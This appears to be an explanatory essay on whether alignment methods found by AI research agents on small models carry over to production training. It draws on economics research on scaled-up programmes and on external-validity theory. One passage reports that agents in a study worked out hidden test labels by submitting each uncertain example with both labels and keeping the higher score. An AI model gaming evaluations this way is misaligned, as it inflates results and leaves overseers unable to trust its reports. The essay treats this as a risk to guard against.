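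Leike also suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times. This would help against luck and simple bugs, but much less against the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because copies of the same model could make the same mistake every time. A commenter on Leike's post adds that such mistakes would be hard to isolate, since even routine coding involves many small judgements about what to plot and which results deserve attention.

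## Why do social programmes lose effect when they are scaled up?

Social programmes often help less when a government extends them nationwide than they did in a small trial. Economists have measured this drop in randomised trials covering millions of people, which provide far more evidence than the few attempts to use agent-found methods on frontier models. The economist John List calls it the voltage effect, after the way voltage falls along a cable.

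List and Omar Al-Ubaydli describe a typical case in *Will It Scale?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024). In a small experiment in Seattle, Uber customers who received a $5 coupon took enough extra rides to cover the cost of the discount. When the offer went to a larger group, there weren't enough drivers, so fares and waiting times rose and overall demand fell.

### List's five threats

Some programmes seem to lose their effect when they are scaled up because they never had one. D.A.R.E. is an American programme to keep children off drugs. An early study in Honolulu found that it was effective, and put the chance of a false positive at 2%. The government expanded the programme, but later studies found that it didn't work.

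The share of apparent successes that are false depends on how many programmes work, as well as on the error rate of the trials. Suppose researchers test 1,000 programmes, of which 100 work. If each trial detects a working programme 80% of the time and wrongly passes an ineffective one 2% of the time, they will find 80 real successes and 18 false ones, so almost one apparent success in five is false. If every success also has to pass a second, independent trial, the false share falls to less than one in a hundred. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, treat deciding when evidence is strong enough to act on as a central part of the scale-up problem.

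People in a trial can also be unusually responsive. For example, early adopters of an energy-saving scheme tend to care more about saving energy than most other customers do.

Programmes can also lose effect because they were tested in unrepresentative situations. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) gives an example from surgery. In the 1990s, two large trials found that an operation on the carotid artery in the neck was fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. But the trials had admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Death rates were significantly higher at other hospitals, where drugs might have been better for some patients.

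Spillovers are effects that people in a programme have on each other or on everyone else. In one test, higher fares led Uber drivers to work longer hours. The benefit was smaller at full scale because drivers spent some of the extra time competing for the same passengers.

Finally, costs can rise. Saudi Arabia has considered teaching Chinese in all its schools. A small trial could hire the few qualified teachers already in the country, but a national programme would probably have to pay others to move there.

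In VoxDev's *Scaling policy ideas in developing countries* (2025), List advises putting more trust in programmes with a simple causal path. One home-visiting programme for young children instead depended on five steps. The visits had to change parents' beliefs, and the parents then needed the resources to invest in their child, had to know how, and had to do it. Their efforts also had to improve the child's results before the study ended. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 59% of the time. At 80% per step, it succeeds only 33% of the time, so a modest weakening at every step removes almost half the effect.

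EM posterior labelling, the method tried on Claude Sonnet 4, depends on a similarly long series of conditions. The first, that the strong model has clear opinions, probably did not hold.

### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge is a small change, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, meant to influence a choice without restricting it or changing the financial incentives. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges in academic journals with those of two American "nudge units", teams that run such trials with government agencies. The units handed over the results of every trial since 2015, including the failures. From both sources, the paper included only randomised trials with a clear control group and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone got vaccinated.

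| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges | 74 | 241 |
| Participants | 505,337 | About 23.6 million |
| Median number of people who received each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Control group that took the desired action | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average increase from a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

The average effect was 84% smaller in the nudge units. Relative to the control groups, it fell from a 33.4% increase to an 8.0% increase, a drop of 76%.

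Most of this gap seems to come from which trials reached the journals, not from what happened when governments adopted nudges. In nine of the journal papers, the strongest result was up to one standard error above the usual threshold for statistical significance, while in only two was it up to one standard error below. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial with no significant result was a tenth as likely to be written up and published as one with a significant result. Correcting for this lowers the average journal effect from 8.7 points to 3.9. They attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, though with a wide margin of error.

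Small samples make selective publication more misleading. A nudge tested on a few hundred people has to show a large effect to reach significance, so the published effects are mostly large. DellaVigna and Linos simulated what would happen if the nudge units' trials had been published as selectively as those in journals. The true average effect was 1.4 points. Selective publication alone would have raised the apparent average to 2.4 points, and adding the journals' small samples would have raised it to about 3.4. Small samples alone would have left the average at 1.4, because they add noise without favouring large effects.

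Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. About 28% of the journal nudges involved in-person contact, compared with fewer than 1% of the units' nudges. The journal nudges with in-person contact had an average effect of 14.8 points. Some of the difference in contact may be a real effect of scale, since a government can email millions of people much more easily than it can visit them. Staff at the units also rated how close their trials came to the design they had wanted at 3 out of 5, while the academics rated theirs at 4.

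The units did not repeat the nudges published in journals, so the comparison can't show how much effect any particular nudge lost. The 2.5-point gap that remains after correcting for selective publication is not statistically significant.

Even with better publication practices, some programmes would still lose effect when scaled up. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines the roles of people's baseline motivation and substitution effects. Substitution can look like improvement when the measure is narrow. If a pharmacy's reminder brings in customers who would otherwise have been vaccinated elsewhere, the pharmacy records a gain but no more people are protected.

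### The same contract under two employers

In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would fund schools to hire teachers on fixed-term contracts, outside the civil service. Trials in several countries had found that such teachers raised test scores at low cost. In principle, these teachers have a strong reason to work hard, because keeping the job depends on doing it well.

*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the government could achieve the same result as a charity. The study randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. Schools in the first group got no extra teacher. Each school in the second group got a contract teacher managed by the government, and each school in the third got one on the same terms managed by the charity World Vision Kenya.

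After 17 months, test scores in the charity's schools were 0.18 standard deviations higher than in the control schools, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The gain in the government's schools was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

These figures depend on a statistical adjustment for starting scores, which were higher in the government's schools. Comparing only the final scores gives a gain of 0.15 for the charity and 0.12 for the government. Bold and colleagues had good reason to adjust, because they assigned the schools by drawing coloured balls from bags when nobody outside the research team had the starting scores, so the imbalance was probably due to chance. Even with the adjustment, the difference between the two employers is significant only at the 10% level in one of their analyses and at the 5% level in another. I think this is fairly good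 evidence of a difference, but weaker than the contrast between 0.18 and 0.02 suggests.

The government filled the teaching post at some point in 88% of its schools, compared with 86% for the charity, although the government's schools had a teacher for slightly less of the time. Teachers hired by the government also waited longer for their salaries, and schools with longer delays tended to show smaller gains.

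Politics may have mattered more. In October 2010, before the trial was over, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union responded to the plan by demanding permanent jobs and union wages for every teacher the government hired. Teachers on government contracts then had less reason to believe their jobs depended on performance, and that belief was a support factor for the scheme. A trial in a few dozen schools would probably not have provoked the union. Bold and colleagues describe their evidence on these causes as more tentative than their main result.

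The largest gains, about 0.4 standard deviations, came in schools where the teacher earned more and the school's management committee was trained to oversee the teacher. Only 16 schools tried that combination, so the figure is uncertain. The versions that did well when the government ran them were not the ones it adopted nationally.

### Early sites for an energy programme

Opower, an American company, sends households reports that compare their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to reduce it. By February 2013, electricity companies had tested the reports in 111 randomised trials involving 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the average effect at the other 101. The prediction should have been fairly easy because the first ten sites were spread across the country and covered more than 500,000 households.

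The reports reduced electricity use by an average of 1.7% at those ten sites and 1.26% at the later sites. Allcott corrected the prediction for differences between households in two ways, but the corrected predictions were still too high, by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points. The second correction made the prediction worse. More of the later homes had electric heating, which was associated with larger savings at the first sites, so the formula wrongly predicted that savings would increase.

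Effects had already shrunk by the time the programme reached its first ten sites. In the academic experiment that inspired it, researchers hung comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb. The experiment's effects were three to six times larger than those at the first ten sites, which implies savings of roughly 5 to 10%.

Allcott found several reasons for the decline among the 111 sites. Companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas adopted the reports sooner, and their customers responded more. Many companies also started with heavy users of electricity, who had more to cut, and added other customers later. Investor-owned companies mostly waited for proof that the reports worked, and the reports had less effect on their customers. But the measured differences between companies explained less than a third of the decline over time.

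This can happen without anyone doing anything wrong, because it makes sense to begin with the customers most likely to respond. But it means that the average result can be misleading even after many successful trials. Allcott estimates that a national programme would save $1.45 billion in its first year, whereas extrapolating from the average of even all 111 sites would give $1.80 billion.

### How well do the threats fit automated research?

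List developed the five threats for programmes that serve people. Applying them to training methods is an interpretation, and some of the threats fit better than others.

| Threat | Counterpart in automated alignment research | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | The winner's curse: the best of 150 methods owes part of its score to luck | Researchers can retrain a small model in an hour or two to check |
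| Unrepresentative people | Agents search on small models with a lot of room to improve | A developer applies the method to one model, not to a population |
| Unrepresentative situations | The proxy task has a weak baseline and no later training | Researchers can copy parts of a training pipeline, but not a national union dispute |
| Spillovers | Fixing one failure worsens another or makes the model refuse harmless requests | These side effects can appear in a small trial, if someone tests for them |
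| Rising costs | Production trials and careful safety tests cost far more than proxy runs | Once trained, a model can serve more users without anyone hiring more teachers |

The nudge study is most relevant to false positives. Like the nudge units' archive, a leaderboard that records every score includes the weak results, so anyone who has it can estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck. A paper about the winning method is more like a journal, which tends to leave weak results out.

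Cheap trials are the biggest advantage that alignment researchers have over economists. Researchers can put a small model through the same training many times, changing one condition each time, whereas economists could not rerun the same 17 months at a Kenyan school with a different employer. But when trials are cheap, agents can also try many more ideas, which makes it more likely that one will look successful by luck. Cheap trials are therefore an advantage only if researchers spend some of the savings on repeating them.

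The threat from unrepresentative people is harder to apply to alignment research. When a social programme grows, it reaches more people, and its effect at scale is an average over all of them. Opower's programme saved electricity at all 111 sites, with effects ranging from 0.50% to 2.63%, so a disappointing site made little difference to the total. A developer who scales up an alignment method may apply it to just one new model, much larger than any in the search. If the method fails on that model, there are no results from other models to offset the failure.

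The 84% drop in the nudge study does not predict how much of its effect an alignment method will lose, because a method's effect can also grow with the size of the model.

I think Allcott's result on early sites does carry over, because it concerns how researchers choose where to test. Chen and colleagues' ten successes all involved well-known failures and models with plenty of room to improve, so they are weaker evidence about an unfamiliar failure than ten successes on randomly chosen failures would be.

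### Testing under full-scale conditions from the start

An ordinary trial compares no programme (option A) with the programme under good conditions (option B). List proposes that the original experiment also test the programme under the constraints it would face at full scale (option C).

When List and colleagues opened a preschool in Chicago Heights, they hired teachers from among the people who would normally apply to work in such a district, because a curriculum used in thousands of schools could not count on exceptional teachers in all of them. Some of the teachers turned out to be excellent anyway, so the researchers could examine how well the curriculum worked with teachers of different abilities.

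Al-Ubaydli and List also describe a case without option C. Opower and Honeywell introduced a smart thermostat that was expected to save a lot of energy, but the savings did not appear at scale because most customers undid the energy-saving settings. Testing the thermostat with the settings customers chose would have revealed the problem.

For a method found by an agent, option C could be a small version of the whole training process. Researchers would start from a model that already had some alignment training, add the method, continue with reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks, and then measure safety and usefulness. An identical run without the method would be the baseline. The trial on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 was partly like this, since it used a frontier model but left out the later training.

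People who work at full scale may be the best judges of which constraints to include. When DellaVigna and Linos asked for predictions of the nudge units' average effect, which was 1.4 percentage points, the median practitioner said 1.95 and the median academic said 4.0. AI could also help identify constraints. In *Using AI to Generate Option C Scaling Ideas*, Fatchen, List and Pagnotta use it to suggest scaling tests for early education programmes. An alignment agent could similarly list the ways its method might fail in production before it starts to search.

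The main objection is that testing under harsh conditions can lead researchers to reject a good idea. Suppose a trial is large enough to detect a programme's effect 80% of the time under ideal conditions. If realistic constraints halve the effect, a trial of the same size will detect it only about 29% of the time, and getting back to 80% takes four times as many participants. Researchers who tested only option C, with a sample sized for option B, would therefore reject many programmes that work. Other ideas might show no effect until someone had improved them under easier conditions.

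List's design partly addresses this because it tests the "best case" version alongside the realistic one. If Bold and colleagues had tested only the government's version in the Kenyan trial, they would have seen an effect near zero and might have concluded that contract teachers don't help. The results from the charity's schools suggested that the idea was sound and that the problem was how the government carried it out. But adding a third group of the same size takes 50% more participants, which makes the trial more expensive, and Al-Ubaydli and List concede that expensive trials would favour famous researchers at elite institutions.

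Agents face a steeper trade-off. If a small version of the full pipeline took ten hours per attempt, five agents could test 24 ideas in 48 hours, compared with the roughly 150 that Chen and colleagues scored for each failure. Researchers would probably do better to search under easy conditions and then run option C on a few varied methods that did well. If one of these fails, they can restore the easy conditions one at a time to find which constraint caused the failure.

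## Can the theory of external validity say in advance whether a result will carry over?

John List's five threats describe what can go wrong when a programme grows. Statisticians and philosophers have also tried to work out the conditions under which a result will carry over. A developer can use their theory to decide what to measure before a production trial, and could probably have used it to predict the poor result on Claude Sonnet 4. The theory is much less useful for guaranteeing success, because a method can fail if even one relevant condition is missing.

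### Internal and external validity

The psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished an experiment's internal validity, which is whether the treatment caused the measured difference, from its external validity, which is where else the treatment would have that effect. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, quote a 1963 definition by Campbell and Stanley, under which external validity concerns the "populations, settings, treatment variables, and measurement variables" to which an effect extends.

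Lucky scores and leaked answers threaten internal validity because they can produce a gain that the method did not cause. Researchers can rule these out and still not know whether the method works in other settings. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) notes that experiments secure internal validity by design but often give little guarantee that the effect holds elsewhere. It also reports that some researchers think a study without internal validity teaches us little, while others want more emphasis on external validity. For an alignment method, internal validity fairly clearly comes first, because if the method didn't cause the gain, there is no effect to transfer.

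Improving one kind of validity can weaken the other. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) applies these ideas to tools meant to help people build AI responsibly. If participants follow a tutorial and explore a dataset with such a tool, researchers can learn whether it is easy to use, but not much about whether it works in practice. A study in a real classroom is more realistic, but students may change classes or drop out. Production trials of alignment methods are similarly realistic, but so much changes at once that a failure is hard to explain.

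### Four kinds of difference

Under a later definition, quoted in EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, external validity concerns whether a causal relationship holds across different persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. These four dimensions fit the Sonnet 4 trial fairly well if "persons" is widened to "units" to cover models and data.

| Dimension | Proxy task | Trial on Claude Sonnet 4 |
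|---|---|---|
| Units | Qwen3-4B-Base and public collections of chat preferences | Claude Sonnet 4 and production comparisons of helpfulness |
| Treatment | EM posterior labelling, as the agents developed it on this data | The same core idea, in configurations chosen for the new setting |
| Outcome | Performance gap recovered (PGR) | Points on a held-out evaluation |
| Context | Training runs of under two hours in a sandbox | Anthropic's production training infrastructure |

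The weak preference margins are harder to classify. If a unit is a single comparison between two responses, they are a difference in units. The proxy data probably included some comparisons with weak margins, so researchers could check how well the method did on those. But if a unit is a whole model, the search used only one student, so it provides no data on how the method's effect varies between models.

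Political scientists distinguish differences in units from differences in context by whether the factor varied within the original experiment. The distinction matters because researchers can adjust a result statistically only for factors that varied.

Predicting the direction of an effect is easier than predicting its size. Researchers can test a method in several settings, chosen so that its effect in production should fall between the smallest and largest effects they observe. If the method helps in all of these settings, it should also help in production. The agents' second method would not meet this condition, because it improved results on mathematics but worsened them on code. A developer usually also needs to know the size of the effect, to decide whether the gain is large enough to justify using the method.

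### Support factors

Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, distinguishes three claims that researchers often conflate: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good trial can establish that a policy works somewhere, but governments and developers need to know whether it will work for them.

A policy usually produces its effect only when other conditions, which Cartwright calls support factors, are in place. In *Evidence alone is not enough*, Hardie and Cartwright (2012) discuss California's attempt to repeat Tennessee's success with smaller school classes. Smaller classes need more teachers and rooms, and anyone who had asked how the policy worked in Tennessee could have checked whether California had them.

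In a simple version of Cartwright's equation, each case has

outcome = a + b × treatment + other causes

and a randomised trial measures

average effect = average of b × change in treatment

Because b stands for all the support factors together, it varies from case to case and is not a fixed property of the treatment. Its average depends on how common each combination of factors is.

With EM posterior labelling, b depends heavily on the strong model's preference margins, since the method corrects few labels when the margins are weak. The method works the same way on the proxy task and in production. But if most production comparisons have weak margins, the average of b is close to zero, and so is the gain.

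Strong margins are only one of the support factors. The teacher also has to make mistakes worth correcting, the strong model's predictions have to be mostly right, and the student has to learn from the better labels.

The usual advice is to look for evidence from similar places. The US Department of Education, for example, told schools to look for trials in "school settings similar to yours". Cartwright thinks it is often better to look for a good mix of support factors (the other conditions a policy needs in order to work) than for the same mix as in the trial. A trial's result is an average over different mixes, and the policy may do a lot of good in some and little good or even harm in others. A developer could follow Cartwright's advice by using EM posterior labelling only on the production comparisons for which the model makes a confident prediction.

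### When the same procedure does a different job

Cartwright's main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. It covered rural areas with about 9 million people, teaching mothers how to feed their children better and supplying extra food. World Bank evaluators credited this and other nutrition programmes with half to three-quarters of the fall in malnutrition there. Bangladesh then copied the programme. Six years later, malnutrition was as common in areas with the programme as in areas without it, although caregivers in the programme areas knew more about nutrition.

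Families in Bangladesh often gave the child the project's food instead of the usual meal, and gave that meal to someone else. The project had also taught the wrong people, because men did the shopping in rural areas and the mother-in-law ran the home in many households.

Cartwright argues that the same general principle may still have held in both places: children eat better when they get extra food and the people who control the food know about nutrition and put the children first. In Tamil Nadu, the project's food was extra, and teaching mothers reached the people who controlled the food. In Bangladesh, the food often wasn't extra, and teaching mothers often didn't reach those people.

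Wen and colleagues' preferred explanation for the Sonnet 4 result has the same form. The general principle might be that a strong model's opinion can correct a weak teacher's labels. Asking for a single letter was a good enough way to get that opinion with the small model but may not have been with Sonnet 4, so the researchers could have repeated the procedure faithfully without reproducing what had made it work.

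### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that most writing on external validity only lists threats to it. They say researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because listing threats looks prudent, while stating assumptions invites criticism. Their own theory makes the assumptions explicit. It addresses transportability, the formal question of whether an effect in one population can be computed from results in another.

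A selection diagram is a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a square added pointing to each variable whose mechanism might differ between the original experiment's population and the target population. Leaving out a square amounts to claiming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both. If every variable has a square, the original experiment is no help, and researchers have to learn the effect from the target alone.

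Suppose a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. The diagram has a square pointing to age but none pointing to the outcome. Then

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all values of z

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group, and the asterisk marks New York. The term do(x) means that researchers set the treatment themselves instead of observing who chose it. To predict the result in New York, they take the results for each age group in Los Angeles and weight them by New York's share of that group. Doing this with and without the treatment and subtracting gives

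effect in the target = Σ (effect within group z) × (target's share of group z)

The formula is valid if the researchers measured z, the treatment does not affect z, and

P(y | do(x), z, setting) = P(y | do(x), z)

The last requirement means that once we know a case's treatment and group, knowing which setting it came from doesn't help us predict its outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables that meets this requirement S-admissible.

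For EM posterior labelling, z could be the strong model's margin on each comparison. The numbers in this example are invented because Wen and colleagues don't report gains by margin.

| Margin | Gain (share of the gap recovered) | Share of proxy data | Share of production data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.70 | 80% | 10% |
| Weak | 0.05 | 20% | 90% |

On the proxy task, the method recovers 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.57 of the gap. The predicted figure for production is 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.115, or about 0.12. The method loses four-fifths of its benefit although it works exactly as well as before on each kind of comparison. (Averaging shares of a gap like this also requires the gap between the teacher and the fully supervised model to be the same size in both groups.)

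To make the prediction, researchers only need to learn how often the model's margins are strong in production. They can find this out by asking the model about a sample of production comparisons, without training anything.

### Choosing the right variable

The formula can give a wrong answer if z is a stand-in for the factor the effect depends on. In a variant of Pearl and Bareinboim's example, nobody recorded age, but the researchers know how well each person speaks the language, which is associated with age. If New Yorkers learn the language younger and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the effect is the same in both cities and reweighting by language skill would introduce an error. If the cities differ in age, the effect may well differ too. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the data on language skill, so they need to know why language skill differs between the cities.

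A preference margin could be a stand-in of this kind for what matters, which is whether the strong model's opinion is correct. On public chat data, a strong margin may usually mean that one response is clearly better, but on production comparisons it might mean only that one is longer or more polite. Grouping comparisons by margin would then put together cases that look alike but respond differently to the method.

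Researchers also have to measure the margins before applying the method. EM posterior labelling trains a student and uses its predictions to revise the labels, so the student's margins are partly a result of the method. Pearl and Bareinboim show that when the treatment affects z, the weights have to be the shares of z in the target after treatment, which are harder to determine.

Medicine has a well-known version of this problem. A drug trial may find that cholesterol predicts heart disease, so researchers use cholesterol as a quicker measure of success. Companies then look for other ways to lower it, and the relationship found in the trial may no longer predict a drug's effect on the disease. An AI agent that raises a benchmark score creates a similar problem, because the benchmark was chosen for predicting behaviour in models that had not been trained to do well on it.

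### Can training runs meet the conditions?

In the drug trial, each patient takes the drug separately, but in training, one student learns from all the examples together. Correct labels on the strong-margin comparisons may teach the student a rule that it also uses on the weak-margin ones. If only 10% of the production data have strong margins, the student might never learn that rule. The gain would then shrink in both groups, and the prediction of 0.12 would be too high. If a few corrected labels are enough to teach the rule, the prediction could instead be too low.

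A whole training run therefore counts as only one observation, and there are very few runs. Each of the agents' weak-to-strong methods has published results in at most four settings. Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, so four results can't show which conditions matter.

Researchers could partly fix this on the small model by building training sets in which 80%, 40% and 10% of the comparisons have strong margins. They could then train six students on each set, three with the method and three without it. At under two hours per run, the 18 runs would take less than 36 hours of computing. If the gain at 10% were 0.03, they would know that the formula's prediction of 0.12 was too optimistic even for the small model.

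The formula also assumes that margins have the same effect in both settings. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) separates three levels at which populations can differ: how common a factor is, how strongly it changes the effect, and whether the causal path exists at all. Reweighting corrects only for the first. For example, extra tuition might help pupils benefit from school in one place but lead classmates to stigmatise them in another. Similarly, Sonnet 4 might have strong preferences that conflict with what the company wants. If the method lost 0.20 on strong-margin production comparisons instead of gaining 0.70, the overall gain would be 0.1 × (−0.20) + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.025.

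One response is sensitivity analysis, which means working out how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the decision. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) is a recent contribution. Suppose a developer would adopt the method for a gain of at least 0.10. The predicted gain of 0.115 falls to that level if the gain on strong-margin comparisons is 0.55 instead of 0.70, or if the gain on weak-margin ones is 0.033 instead of 0.05. The decision is therefore much more sensitive to the weak-margin figure, which researchers know less precisely because it comes from only 20% of the proxy data. If every comparison is equally noisy, the production estimate has about twice the standard error of the proxy estimate.

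A more basic difficulty is that nobody may know which conditions matter. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method relies on background knowledge of where the populations differ. For EM posterior labelling, the code shows the role of the margins. But Wen and colleagues describe another of the agents' ideas, overlap density, as "alien", and it would be harder to list everything that could stop it from working. If a condition is forgotten, the diagram will have no square for it, and the formula will still produce a precise-looking number.

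Some kinds of production cases may also never occur on the proxy task. For example, a small model can't complete the long tasks on which some failures appear. If 40% of production cases are of a kind the small model never produces, reweighting its results can't estimate the method's effect on them. Suppose the average gain on the other 60% is 0.12. If the gain on the unseen cases could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall gain could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.47, or below 0.07 if the method can do harm. Only a theory of how the method works, or a test on a more capable model, can narrow that range.

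### The extrapolator's circle

Checking all these conditions can require so much knowledge of the target that the original experiment becomes unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. For example, researchers test chemicals on rats because they can't deliberately expose people to them. To know that rats are a good guide, they need to know that the chemical acts the same way in people, but if they knew that, they wouldn't need the rats. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, Trott argues that many problems in research on language models are also questions about the limits of extrapolation.

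The circle arises when a developer checks whether the gain on strong-margin comparisons is still 0.70 on a production model. The most direct check is to train that model with and without the method, but this is the production trial the prediction was supposed to replace.

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in an animal, then compare only the steps where people are most likely to differ. A late step through which the whole effect must pass is a useful one to compare, because any important earlier difference should show up there.

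Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, which caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxin had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes it too. Researchers compared how the three species process the poison and found that mice were extremely good at detoxifying it at a later stage, while rats and humans were not. Human cells in the laboratory also showed the same kind of DNA damage as rat cells. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better guide to humans without running an experiment on people.

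Khosrowi doubts that this will help much with new policies. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed, so there were human data to examine. A policy that nobody has tried in the target has produced no such data there. For example, free bed nets reduce malaria only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Before anyone hands out nets, statistics from the target can't show how people will use them. Khosrowi suggests looking for other evidence, such as asking local people what they would do with a net.

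Developers are in a better position, because they can often run only the early steps of a method on the production model. EM posterior labelling can help only through the corrected labels, since the student answers alone after training. Researchers could take 500 production comparisons with carefully checked answers, apply the first round of corrections, and count how many labels improve.

Suppose the teacher gets 350 of the 500 labels right. On the proxy task, the method might change 100 labels, fixing 75 and spoiling 25, which would raise accuracy from 70% to 80%. If it changes only five production labels, fixing three and spoiling two, accuracy rises to 70.2%. A gain that small gives little reason to pay for a production training run until someone finds a better way to question the model.

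This check avoids the circularity because it needs only a few hundred trusted answers and no training. It can reveal a likely failure much more reliably than it can confirm a success, because better labels may still add nothing to the rest of production training. It also covers only the first round of corrections, before the student's own predictions are used.

The aflatoxin research suggests that a developer could also use such comparisons to choose which small model the agents search on. The developer would measure margins on production data for the frontier model and several small ones, then pick the small model that resembles the frontier model most closely. Or the agents could search on the target model itself, which would leave much less to extrapolate. Anthropic had one agent do this with an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8.

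Any of these comparisons can also go out of date. In *Knowledge Decays*, Munger (2019) uses "temporal validity" to mean whether a finding still holds later, and argues that knowledge can decay quickly when the thing under study is changing fast. Developers often replace their models and revise their training data, so a measurement of one model's margins may not describe its successor, though measuring them again takes little effort.

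## What evidence would justify using an agent-found method in production?

A high score on the proxy task is a good reason to keep testing a method, but before adding it to production training, a developer needs to know that the gain is real and will last to the end of training without unacceptable drawbacks. The table lists eight criteria. "Proposed here" marks those inferred from the evidence on transfer, not taken from a published recommendation.

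| Criterion | Failure it detects | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A final test that played no part in selection, with the analysis fixed beforehand | Luck, leaked answers, fitting to the search benchmarks | Wen and colleagues recommend entirely new datasets; fixing the analysis is proposed here |
| Several datasets and model families during the search | Methods that exploit one dataset or one model | Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues for datasets; model families proposed here |
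| The effect measured at three or more model sizes | Gains that fade with scale | Proposed here |
| A stated mechanism, with its support factors measured on the target before training | Missing support factors | Proposed here, following Cartwright and Steel |
| Comparison with the tuned production recipe | Gains that the developer already has | Proposed here |
| A retest after later training | Gains that later training removes | Proposed here; Chen and colleagues list this as untested |
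| Side-effect checks that state the smallest loss they can detect | Safety gained by making the model less useful | Chen and colleagues for the checks; the stated limit as a condition is proposed here |
| Enough data to detect the smallest gain worth having | Mistaking noise for a gain, or missing a real one | Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* |

### A test that nobody has used

Someone outside the search should control the final test. Before the developer scores the method, that person writes down the benchmark, the number of training runs, the smallest gain that would count, and what will happen if a run crashes. The developer then scores the method once and reports the score.

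Scoring only once matters because agents that see nothing but a score can still work out test answers by comparing one score with another. Agents in Wen and colleagues' study did this with the five test examples they were least sure of. They submitted each example with both possible labels, left everything else unchanged, and kept the label that scored higher.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a precaution similar to the hidden tests that Zhou and colleagues used. The study used agents to improve other research agents and kept four outside benchmarks out of the selection of candidates. The gains carried over to those benchmarks, and some of the largest were in weather forecasting, a kind of problem absent from the search.

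Fixing the analysis in advance guards against choosing a measure because it happens to show a gain. An analyst who can choose among five independent measures after seeing the results has a 23% chance of finding at least one false "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. With ten measures, one for each of ten alignment failures, the chance is 40%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this by counting every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. Under one of its corrections, the strongest of ten results has to pass a 0.5% threshold instead of a 5% one. Detecting a gain of the same size then takes about 1.7 times as much data.

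Each test takes few resources to run, but a developer can use it only once. A developer who evaluates many methods therefore needs a steady supply of new tests, and building them requires skilled people. Chen and colleagues inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark.

### More models and more sizes

Chen and colleagues' agents had several benchmarks for each failure but only one model to work on. Researchers could instead train every candidate on two small models from different developers and include both results in the geometric mean. This would double the training needed per attempt, so a team would score about 75 methods instead of 150. Testing fewer methods should reduce the final improvement only modestly, because most of the improvement in these searches came early.

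If training cost grows in proportion to model size, measuring the effect with one run each at 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters costs 21 times as much as the smallest run alone. The Muon results showed that researchers also have to retune the settings at each size, which adds to the cost.

Testing a method at three model sizes can reveal a trend, but it can't forecast the result on a frontier model. Suppose the method gains 12, 9 and 6 points at those sizes. If the gain keeps falling by three points for every fourfold increase in size, it will be below one point at 375 billion parameters. But if each measured gain has a standard error of two points, the 95% interval for that forecast runs from about −7 to 9 points. After such a decline, it makes sense to test one more size before paying for a production trial.

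### A mechanism that someone can check

Before training the production model, the developer should write down the conditions the method needs to work, then measure whether they hold. For EM posterior labelling, this means measuring preference margins on production comparisons and counting how many labels the method corrects.

The best human proposal for deception in Chen and colleagues' study includes similar measurements. The first step is to ask the model about 1,000 short science questions, each in two or three wordings, and keep the facts that the model gets right almost every time. The second is to put the model under pressure on those facts and record how often it gives in. The proposal uses these steps to build training data, but a developer could run them on a production model without training anything. If the model gave in on only 3% of the pressured prompts, the method could improve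 its score on them by at most three percentage points.

Agents could do much of this work. When Wen and colleagues let agents choose their own workflow, the agents tested an idea's premise with quick, low-compute experiments and began full training only if the premise held.

The explanation of why a method works may be wrong, so researchers should also test it on the small model by removing the part that is supposed to make the method work. For example, they could train the model with the agents' deception method but leave out the matching true statements. If the method does just as well, the stated reason for including those statements is wrong, and conditions derived from it are a poor guide to production.

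### The production recipe, with and without the method

In the fairest comparison, the developer trains two copies of the same checkpoint on the tuned production recipe, adds the method to one of them, and gives both the same amount of compute. If the method adds data, that data should replace an equal amount of the usual mixture. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether the method helped or the model trained for longer.

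Both copies then go through the remaining stages of training, and the developer measures the difference again. If a ten-point lead shrinks to four, 60% of the method's advantage is gone, even if the final model is very safe.

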